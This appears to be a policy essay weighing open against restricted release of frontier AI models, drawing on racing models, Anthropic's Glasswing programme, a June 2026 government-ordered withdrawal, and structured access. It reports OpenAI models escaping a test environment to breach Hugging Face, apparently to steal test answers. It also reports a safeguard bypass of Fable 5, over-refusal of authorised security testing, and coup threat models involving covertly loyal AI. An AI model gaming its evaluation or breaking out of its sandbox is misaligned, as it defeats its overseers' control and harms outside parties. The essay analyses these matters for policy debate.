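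Bostrom asked how openness would affect, in the long term, both the control problem and the political problem of making sure that whoever controls very advanced AI uses it for the common good. He expected openness to speed up progress only modestly and to have a larger effect on how close competitors are to each other. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more laboratories stay near the front.

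Suppose a developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If it has a one-year lead, it can do the work and still be first, but if its lead is only two months, it would have to let a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. With many competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

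Bostrom also thought openness could make AI safer in some ways. Outsiders can spot mistakes a laboratory has missed. This may matter more for safety than for ability, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a company does, since safety benefits everyone and the company receives only part of that benefit. He therefore wanted laboratories to be open about their safety methods, goals and plans. But he tentatively thought that openness about code and research could do harm close to the arrival of very advanced AI, mainly because the leading laboratory would lose its chance to slow down.

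It's unclear how much of this applies to open weights. Releasing a finished model reveals less about how to build the next one than publishing the research behind it would. But a competitor can train the model further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and so start much closer to the frontier than it would on its own.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically, as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

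A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

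*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams are completely safe. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Extra teams make everyone more reckless because a team pays for its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more competitors it wins less often.

The formulas for all three cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied give the following chances of disaster when *e* = 0.5.

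| What each team knows | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and with five teams a weak one seldom wins. Knowing rivals' capabilities is also dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a leader that can't see its rivals may not. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With two teams that know nobody's capability and the importance of skill (*μ*)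 set at 1, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 0 to 50 percent.

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, with no regulators, lawsuits, or small accidents that might make the teams more careful. It is most useful for showing which changes make a race more or less dangerous. Openness probably lets more teams compete for the lead and makes skill matter less in deciding who wins, and both usually raise the risk.

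The *n* in the model is the number of developers, not users. If Anthropic lets only fifty companies use a model, it still has as many competitors as before. The argument therefore supports keeping weights and research from other developers, or merging laboratories, much more than restricting customers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though this would create stronger gatekeepers.

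Developers seem to feel the pressure. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. All three work for companies that keep their best models closed, so secrecy hasn't prevented a race. Strong open models could bring in more competitors, but they could also slow the race if Ball is right that they reduce the money available for the next model.

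### What Anthropic asked for

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business after it declined to sign the July letter. Amodei wrote in his statement that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous abilities "a public good", because people could use them for just the cost of computing.

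He also thought that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing for safety. He worried about terrorists and hackers, who were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and could download the weights regardless of the law.

Amodei's first concern, ahead of misuse, was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Such a model would be in very few hands, so having few holders is reassuring only if they can be trusted.

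Amodei asked for three measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

Chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which helps explain the suspicion about its motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, critics reply that chip controls encourage China to build up its own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique. The two sides partly agree on distillation, since the signatories of the July letter also want targeted action against unlawful copying, although they would protect ordinary uses of the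 technique.

Testing is the measure that affects open weights most directly. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, and would use the results to decide whether an open model is too risky. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure and opposes rules that penalise them. A common test could in principle satisfy both sides, but in practice it might affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can still sell it with stronger monitoring, but the only remedy for an open model may be to keep its weights private. Compulsory testing could therefore amount to a ban on open weights for the strongest models, although each decision would depend on evidence about a particular model.

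Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were worldwide and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from them too. Without that cooperation, an American testing rule could delay American open models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

### Why "early" matters

Most of these arguments are strongest when an ability is new, because defenders haven't yet fixed the flaws the model can find, testers don't yet know what it can do, and few people have experience with its failures. Restricting access for a while helps mainly if people use the time to reduce these problems. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months and nobody fixes anything, the delay mostly postpones the danger.

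The developer also cannot stop the period from ending. If open models are four to seven months behind at hacking, defenders have roughly that long. A few holders can make the period longer only if they slow down the developers behind them, which is the purpose of Amodei's chip controls. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to find some serious flaws, but most organisations need longer to repair their systems.

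Permanent control is much harder to justify on these grounds. The benefit of waiting shrinks as defences improve, while the harm to startups continues and the few holders keep their power. The exception is an ability that may never have a good defence, such as making a pandemic virus. The argument about numbers would apply to any model with that ability, however old, until a good defence existed.

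Bostrom considered the opposite order, in which laboratories start open and become closed when AI becomes dangerous. This would bring the early benefits of openness without making the final race closer, and OpenAI has roughly followed this order. But he noted that if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. A promise to restrict a model only temporarily has the same weakness if the company that profits from the restriction decides when it ends.

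## What has restricted access achieved, and what has it cost?

In 2026 Anthropic let about 200 organisations use a model that it considered too dangerous for the public. They found thousands of serious flaws in important software, but repairs have been slow, and within about a month anyone could buy access to a comparable model from OpenAI. The episode somewhat supports the idea that restricted access gives defenders a head start. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models from everyone for 18 days, an example of what critics of concentrated control fear.

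### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them were to use Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It offered up to $100 million of free use, or up to $2 million each if split equally among 50 organisations. The normal price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

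On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, presumably to stop anyone stealing access through a careless partner.

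This left out nearly everyone who writes or runs software. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such abilities. Even if only 200,000 did, 200 partners would be 0.1 percent of them. JPMorgan was the only bank in the first group, S&P Global reported. A vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said banks of all sizes were concerned about access, and British banks still had no access in late May, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

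The US government influenced Anthropic's choice of partners. The Next Web reported that no European government had access when euro-area finance ministers met to discuss the model, and that the White House had spent weeks blocking a plan to add about 70 organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later list of 111 organisations that the government approved. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of links to China. This damaged the government's trust in Anthropic shortly before the dispute in June.

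### How many flaws did anyone fix?

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most had found hundreds each. Anthropic gave no total for repairs, but Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it found in one version of Firefox. It had found fewer than a tenth as many when it used an older Claude model on an earlier version.

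Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published more detail about that search. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious, and the model's count would be about 60 percent too high. It is unclear how thoroughly the partners checked their 10,000.

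Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. The share was low partly because many reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

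The proportion had not improved by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, or 12 percent. This count is not directly comparable with the one in May, because it includes less serious flaws and flaws found by other Claude models. Some reports may be false alarms, since no outside firm had checked 3,225 of them, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Even so, the true number of repairs would have to be about four times the known number to reach half of the reports.

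A better model can't help much when maintainers already receive more reports of flaws than they can fix. Suppose they receive 100 reports a week and can fix 15. After 20 weeks, 1,700 flaws remain. If a better model doubles the number of reports, 3,700 remain and maintainers have still fixed only 300. Choosing the 300 most dangerous flaws to fix would help, but extra programmers would help more.

Companies that could repair their own code fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers that spring, and they used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that being able to repair the code mattered at least as much as access to the strongest model.

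### How long did the head start last?

On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. Willison pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user.

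Anthropic's partners had a better tool than other defenders for at most 23 days after the announcement. Their lead over attackers lasted longer, because OpenAI could still block dangerous requests and ban the people who made them. Nobody could do that with GLM-5.3 once Zhipu published its weights, about five months after Glasswing began. Even then, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software apparently remained unfixed.

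Anthropic had expected more time. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. When Anthropic announced the restriction, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that it "sounds necessary to me", since Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A few weeks is enough to repair a browser that updates itself, and that alone protects a great many people.

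### The June withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy was also worried about other companies' models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

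The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

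Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also told Anthropic about the bypass. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

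Anthropic later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, though some worked for companies with a stake in the matter, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner.

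If Anthropic's results are right, the bypass added very little risk, and withdrawing Fable 5 did not take the ability away from anyone who could use another model. The government may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published the evaluation. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for it and for confirmation of whether officials had tested every company's models against the same standard.

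On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, just over 18 days after it became unavailable. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

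In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on its future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. According to Anthropic, the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes the emergency order hard to justify.

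### What did customers lose?

Nobody has published an estimate of what the withdrawal cost startups or other businesses. The cost was probably small for most of them, because few could have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The founders of the plumbers' invoice app could have gone back to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. Companies that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost more, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss also hurt the cyber defences of American allies.

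The larger effect was on what customers expect. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says the possibility that the United States could cut off access was something "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend", though he still thought most executives put cost and performance first. Consultants at the research firm Gartner advised companies to stop tying their most important work to one model or provider (Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, in *First Takes*).

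A second supplier gives less protection if the same event could stop both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25 percent. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the chance of losing both is about 2.6 percent, or about ten times as high.

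Such an order is plausible, since OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the US government's request. A startup that wants protection from both the government and its supplier would need a model outside American control, or one it can run itself.

### Help for companies that were already large

Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. Three of the partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products. In April, a startup that sold a service for finding software flaws had to compete with them without Mythos Preview, the best tool, and without a share of the $100 million. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use Mythos Preview to improve their own products, and they also sold access to it through their cloud services.

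Anthropic had a good reason to choose these partners. A flaw in Windows or in Apple's software puts hundreds of millions of people at risk, including the customers of startups, and only Microsoft or Apple can repair it. But choosing organisations by how many people an attack would affect also means choosing large ones, so we cannot tell from the list of partners whether Anthropic wanted to protect the most people or to please its most valuable customers.

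How the partners used the model would be better evidence. If CrowdStrike used it only to repair its own code, security startups lost little and benefited from a safer internet, but if CrowdStrike used it to build a better product for sale, it got a commercial advantage from a safety programme. Anthropic's May update mostly describes partners finding and repairing flaws in their own software, though it also mentions a partner bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. It gives no example of a product built for sale, but Anthropic would have had little reason to advertise one. Any such advantage was also brief, because other security companies could use GPT-5.5 by the end of April.

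### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate the danger of its models and reasons to play it down. Calling a model too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive, and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought the June order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

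But Anthropic earns nothing from a model it can't sell. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release of a Mythos-level model. It released Fable 5 a week later. By then it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards, and outside testers, including the British and American governments, had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. The work may have been finished that week. But Anthropic had also just filed to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected the release date.

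Customers can't always see what a developer has decided, either. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed hidden limits on the model's abilities the day after the launch, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". With open weights, a researcher can at least compare the model with an earlier copy and knows that it won't suddenly change.

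Amazon's position was even more complicated because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Claude to its own customers, and was a Glasswing partner. Its report may have been a responsible warning, and it hurt Amazon too, since its customers lost Fable 5. The government was not neutral either. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment.

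These conflicts of interest don't prove that any claim about danger is false, but they are a reason to rely more on people who don't profit from the answer. The British tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the danger to attract attention. Anthropic also publishes a coded fingerprint of each flaw it plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to see whether the finding has been changed. But a fingerprint doesn't show whether a flaw was dangerous or whether anyone else would have found it.

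### Could control of AI become political control?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, even a democratic one. Anyone who attempted this in the past needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that can do these people's work might not refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with an independent 90 percent chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do is about 12 percent. If AI systems that always comply replace 18 of them, it rises to 81 percent.

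"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. The head of a government or company could make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people then use. And a few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, planning and weapons development. The third danger is a direct objection to keeping the first powerful systems in few hands, because doing so could create the exclusive access the paper warns about.

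Glasswing is weak evidence for this fear because the partners were competitors in many industries and countries, the British government tested the model, and the model's existence was public. A secret model that only the developer's own staff had would be much more worrying. The June order is better evidence, though not of a coup. A government used one private letter to take a product away from the public within hours, and it got promises about future models before restoring access. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid conflict with the White House.

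Wide release would have weakened the government's power to take AI away from its citizens, but it would also have weakened a check on the government's use of AI against them. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms mattered because the Pentagon could not run Claude without the company. An army that wants an open model for surveillance can download one, and no company can prevent it by refusing. Which effect matters more depends on whether the government already has a good model of its own. If it does, a company's refusal does little to restrain it, and citizens probably gain from having models too.

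Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that don't require anyone to publish weights. They want developers to train AI systems not to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, disclose what their most capable systems can do, and share those abilities with several independent groups. A parliament, the courts and rival companies could have access to a closed model. This would protect against a coup by a single faction, but it would do much less for startups, because the groups that most need access as a political check are not the ones most likely to found companies.

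### The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face

A developer can keep a model closed and still lose control of it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing, with safeguards off, how well its models could attack software. The models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test, as Willison explains. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

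Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models on the site. When the company published this on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later.

OpenAI was also slow to explain what had happened. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for more information. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Other laboratories run similar tests and could have used the details to check their own systems. When only the developer has the model and the records,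 outsiders depend on what it chooses to disclose.

The break-in also shows how restrictions can hurt defenders. OpenAI had a model with its safeguards off, while its victim, Hugging Face, had to examine the attack with an open model after closed ones refused. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

People who favour restricted release can reply that this was one accident at one company, which could stop the test and improve its defences. If thousands of people could download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, there could be many more such accidents, and some of those responsible would never admit to them. That is a good argument against releasing the model OpenAI was testing, but it depends on the few holders of such models being careful. OpenAI was not careful enough, despite having more money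 and expertise than almost anyone else who might run such a test, so closed models need outside inspection.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Glasswing's effect is hard to measure because no one can observe how many attacks would have succeeded without it, and attackers rarely reveal which flaws they knew about. Some of the repairs would have happened anyway. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, found several cases in Anthropic's records where a repair seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In another case, the security firm AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

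Researchers could measure part of this by taking a program as it was in April and searching it again with a model that was publicly available at the time. Suppose Mythos Preview had found 400 serious flaws and the public model finds 60 of them. Restricted access would then have helped defenders find 340 flaws that they would probably have missed. If the public model finds 360 of the 400, that number falls to 40. The experiment would also show how many of the flaws an attacker with the public model could have found, which matters just as much.

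Another comparison is between the first 50 partners and the next 150, who got Mythos Preview about two months later. If the first group later suffered fewer serious break-ins, after allowing for both groups' earlier records, that would suggest the extra time helped. But Anthropic did not choose the groups at random. The first was mostly big technology companies, which already had strong security teams, and the second included hospitals and water suppliers, which often run old software.

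The effect of the June order is even harder to judge. Nobody has reported that an attacker used Amazon's technique to cause harm, which fits both Anthropic's view that the technique was trivial and the view that the government acted in time. The harm to startups would be easier to study, by comparing those that had moved to Fable 5 with similar ones that used OpenAI's models during the same 18 days. But nobody had used Fable 5 for more than a few days, so even a careful study would provide little evidence about the effect of losing a model that a company had spent a year building on.

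## Can access be widened in steps?

Developers can widen access in steps, and some already do. They can sell a model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, give vetted users a fuller version, and publish the weights after defenders have had time to prepare. This works better against hacking than against biological weapons, and it suits an invoicing startup better than one that sells security tests. Current safety laws cover almost no startups, so these laws probably do little to protect the largest companies from competition. But neither gradual release nor these laws stop a developer that controls access from mistreating the startups that depend on it.

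### A public version and a fuller one

Toby Shevlane, an Oxford researcher, described the method in *Structured Access* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. A developer can let people use a model without giving them the model file, which they could copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only some of the rooms in a building.

*Use controls* limit who may use the model and what for. When OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, an early language model, it let customers extract keywords from text, forbade spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. *Modification and reproduction controls* keep customers from undoing those limits, for instance by retraining the model or by collecting enough of its answers to train a copy. A developer that keeps the model file private can also withdraw an ability later found to be dangerous.

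Publishing only part of a model doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it fully. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, but these were worse at harmless tasks too.

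In June 2026, Anthropic followed Shevlane's pattern by releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected partners. If a model refuses to write hacking tools, the founders of the plumbers' invoice app lose almost nothing, but a startup that tests its clients' security may lose the ability it needs most.

A filter alone serves such a startup badly. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter blocks 99 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. Most of those probably come from security workers, whose questions look like an attacker's. Vetting these workers once and then relaxing the filter for them would remove most of the false alarms.

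The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that commercial models regularly refuse to help with security tests, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. Testers can avoid these refusals by running an open model. The firm recommends tiered access, with real accountability for those who get the fuller version.

Restricted release addresses two premises of the safety case, that wide access multiplies the people able to cause harm and that nobody can undo a release. It does not address the concern about gatekeepers raised in the economic case, and may make that problem worse, because the terms that protect a model's safeguards by keeping customers from copying it also keep startups from training their own models to replace it.

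Shevlane replies that governments, rather than the developer, could set standards for who gets which abilities, as they do for the sale of alcohol. He also doubts that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mainly help the police, who can legally use them, and an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. Publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it.

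This is a good reply to someone who wants democratic control of AI, but it is less useful to a startup, which mostly wants another supplier if its current one refuses to serve it. A government that decides who gets access can also deny it, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

### The adaptation buffer

Restricted release gives defenders time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between when a dangerous ability appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

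Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people would attempt them, but she objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. If the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $1 billion to build, and the cost falls tenfold each year, then building a model with the same ability costs $1 million three years later. A government that began by watching a few giant data centres would have to watch thousands of companies, and eventually people with a good graphics card.

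Nuclear weapons are different because they still need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to track. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling them has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Or testers can recognise the danger sooner, so that preparation starts before the ability fully arrives. In 2025 she thought the buffer for help with known biological threats had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

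The preparations need not involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of power and water systems, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such measures should complement efforts to control what AI systems can do, and defined resilience as the capacity to adapt.

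Adaptation lowers the risk by making each misuse less likely to succeed, without reducing the number of holders. In the earlier example of a thousand holders, better defences that made each holder ten times less likely to cause a disaster would cut the total risk from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

The buffer can be too short, as it apparently was for most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported in 2026. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The buffer offers little reassurance about AI systems that escape human control. Toner doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against them, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

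### How long should a developer wait?

A simple example shows how to choose a delay. Suppose the public loses 100 units of benefit for each month without a new model. Withholding it for the first month prevents 300 units of harm. Defenders then repair half of the remaining weaknesses each month, so each further month of delay prevents half as much harm as the one before.

| Month of waiting | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Total gain so far |
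|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Second | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Third | 75 | 100 | 225 |
| Fourth | 37.5 | 100 | 162.5 |

Two months is the best delay. A three-month delay still does more good than harm in total, but the third month makes the result 25 units worse. The developer should wait another month only if that month would do more good than harm.

If a rival releases an equivalent model, equally easy to misuse, after one month, attackers can use that model, so waiting a second month averts no harm. The second month still loses up to 100 units of benefit, depending on how many customers can't switch to the rival. If the developer only suspects that the rival will release, and its own customers can't switch, a second month is worthwhile only if the chance of that release is below one in three. At one in three, the expected harm averted is two-thirds of 150, or 100 units,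 which equals the benefit lost.

If a rival offers an equivalent closed model, a developer may still have some reason to wait, because the rival can act against misuse, as OpenAI could with GPT-5.5. Waiting becomes pointless only when a rival's model gives attackers everything they would have got from the developer's own.

The best delay depends just as much on the speed of repair. If the harm averted falls by only 10 percent a month, as it might for a biological threat, the best delay is 11 months. Open models have been matching the hacking abilities of closed ones in four to seven months. If they caught up equally fast in biology, a developer acting alone could not keep the ability out of open models for 11 months.

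Releasing a model in steps can do better than a single delay. Suppose that monitoring an API prevents 80 percent of the harm, and that the API gives the public 70 of the 100 units of monthly benefit. Opening the API at once is worthwhile because it adds 70 units of benefit and 60 units of harm in the first month. Withholding the weights for three months then prevents 240, 120 and 60 units of harm in successive months and forgoes 30 units of benefit each month. The net gain over publishing the weights at once is 330 units, compared with 250 for withholding everything for two months.

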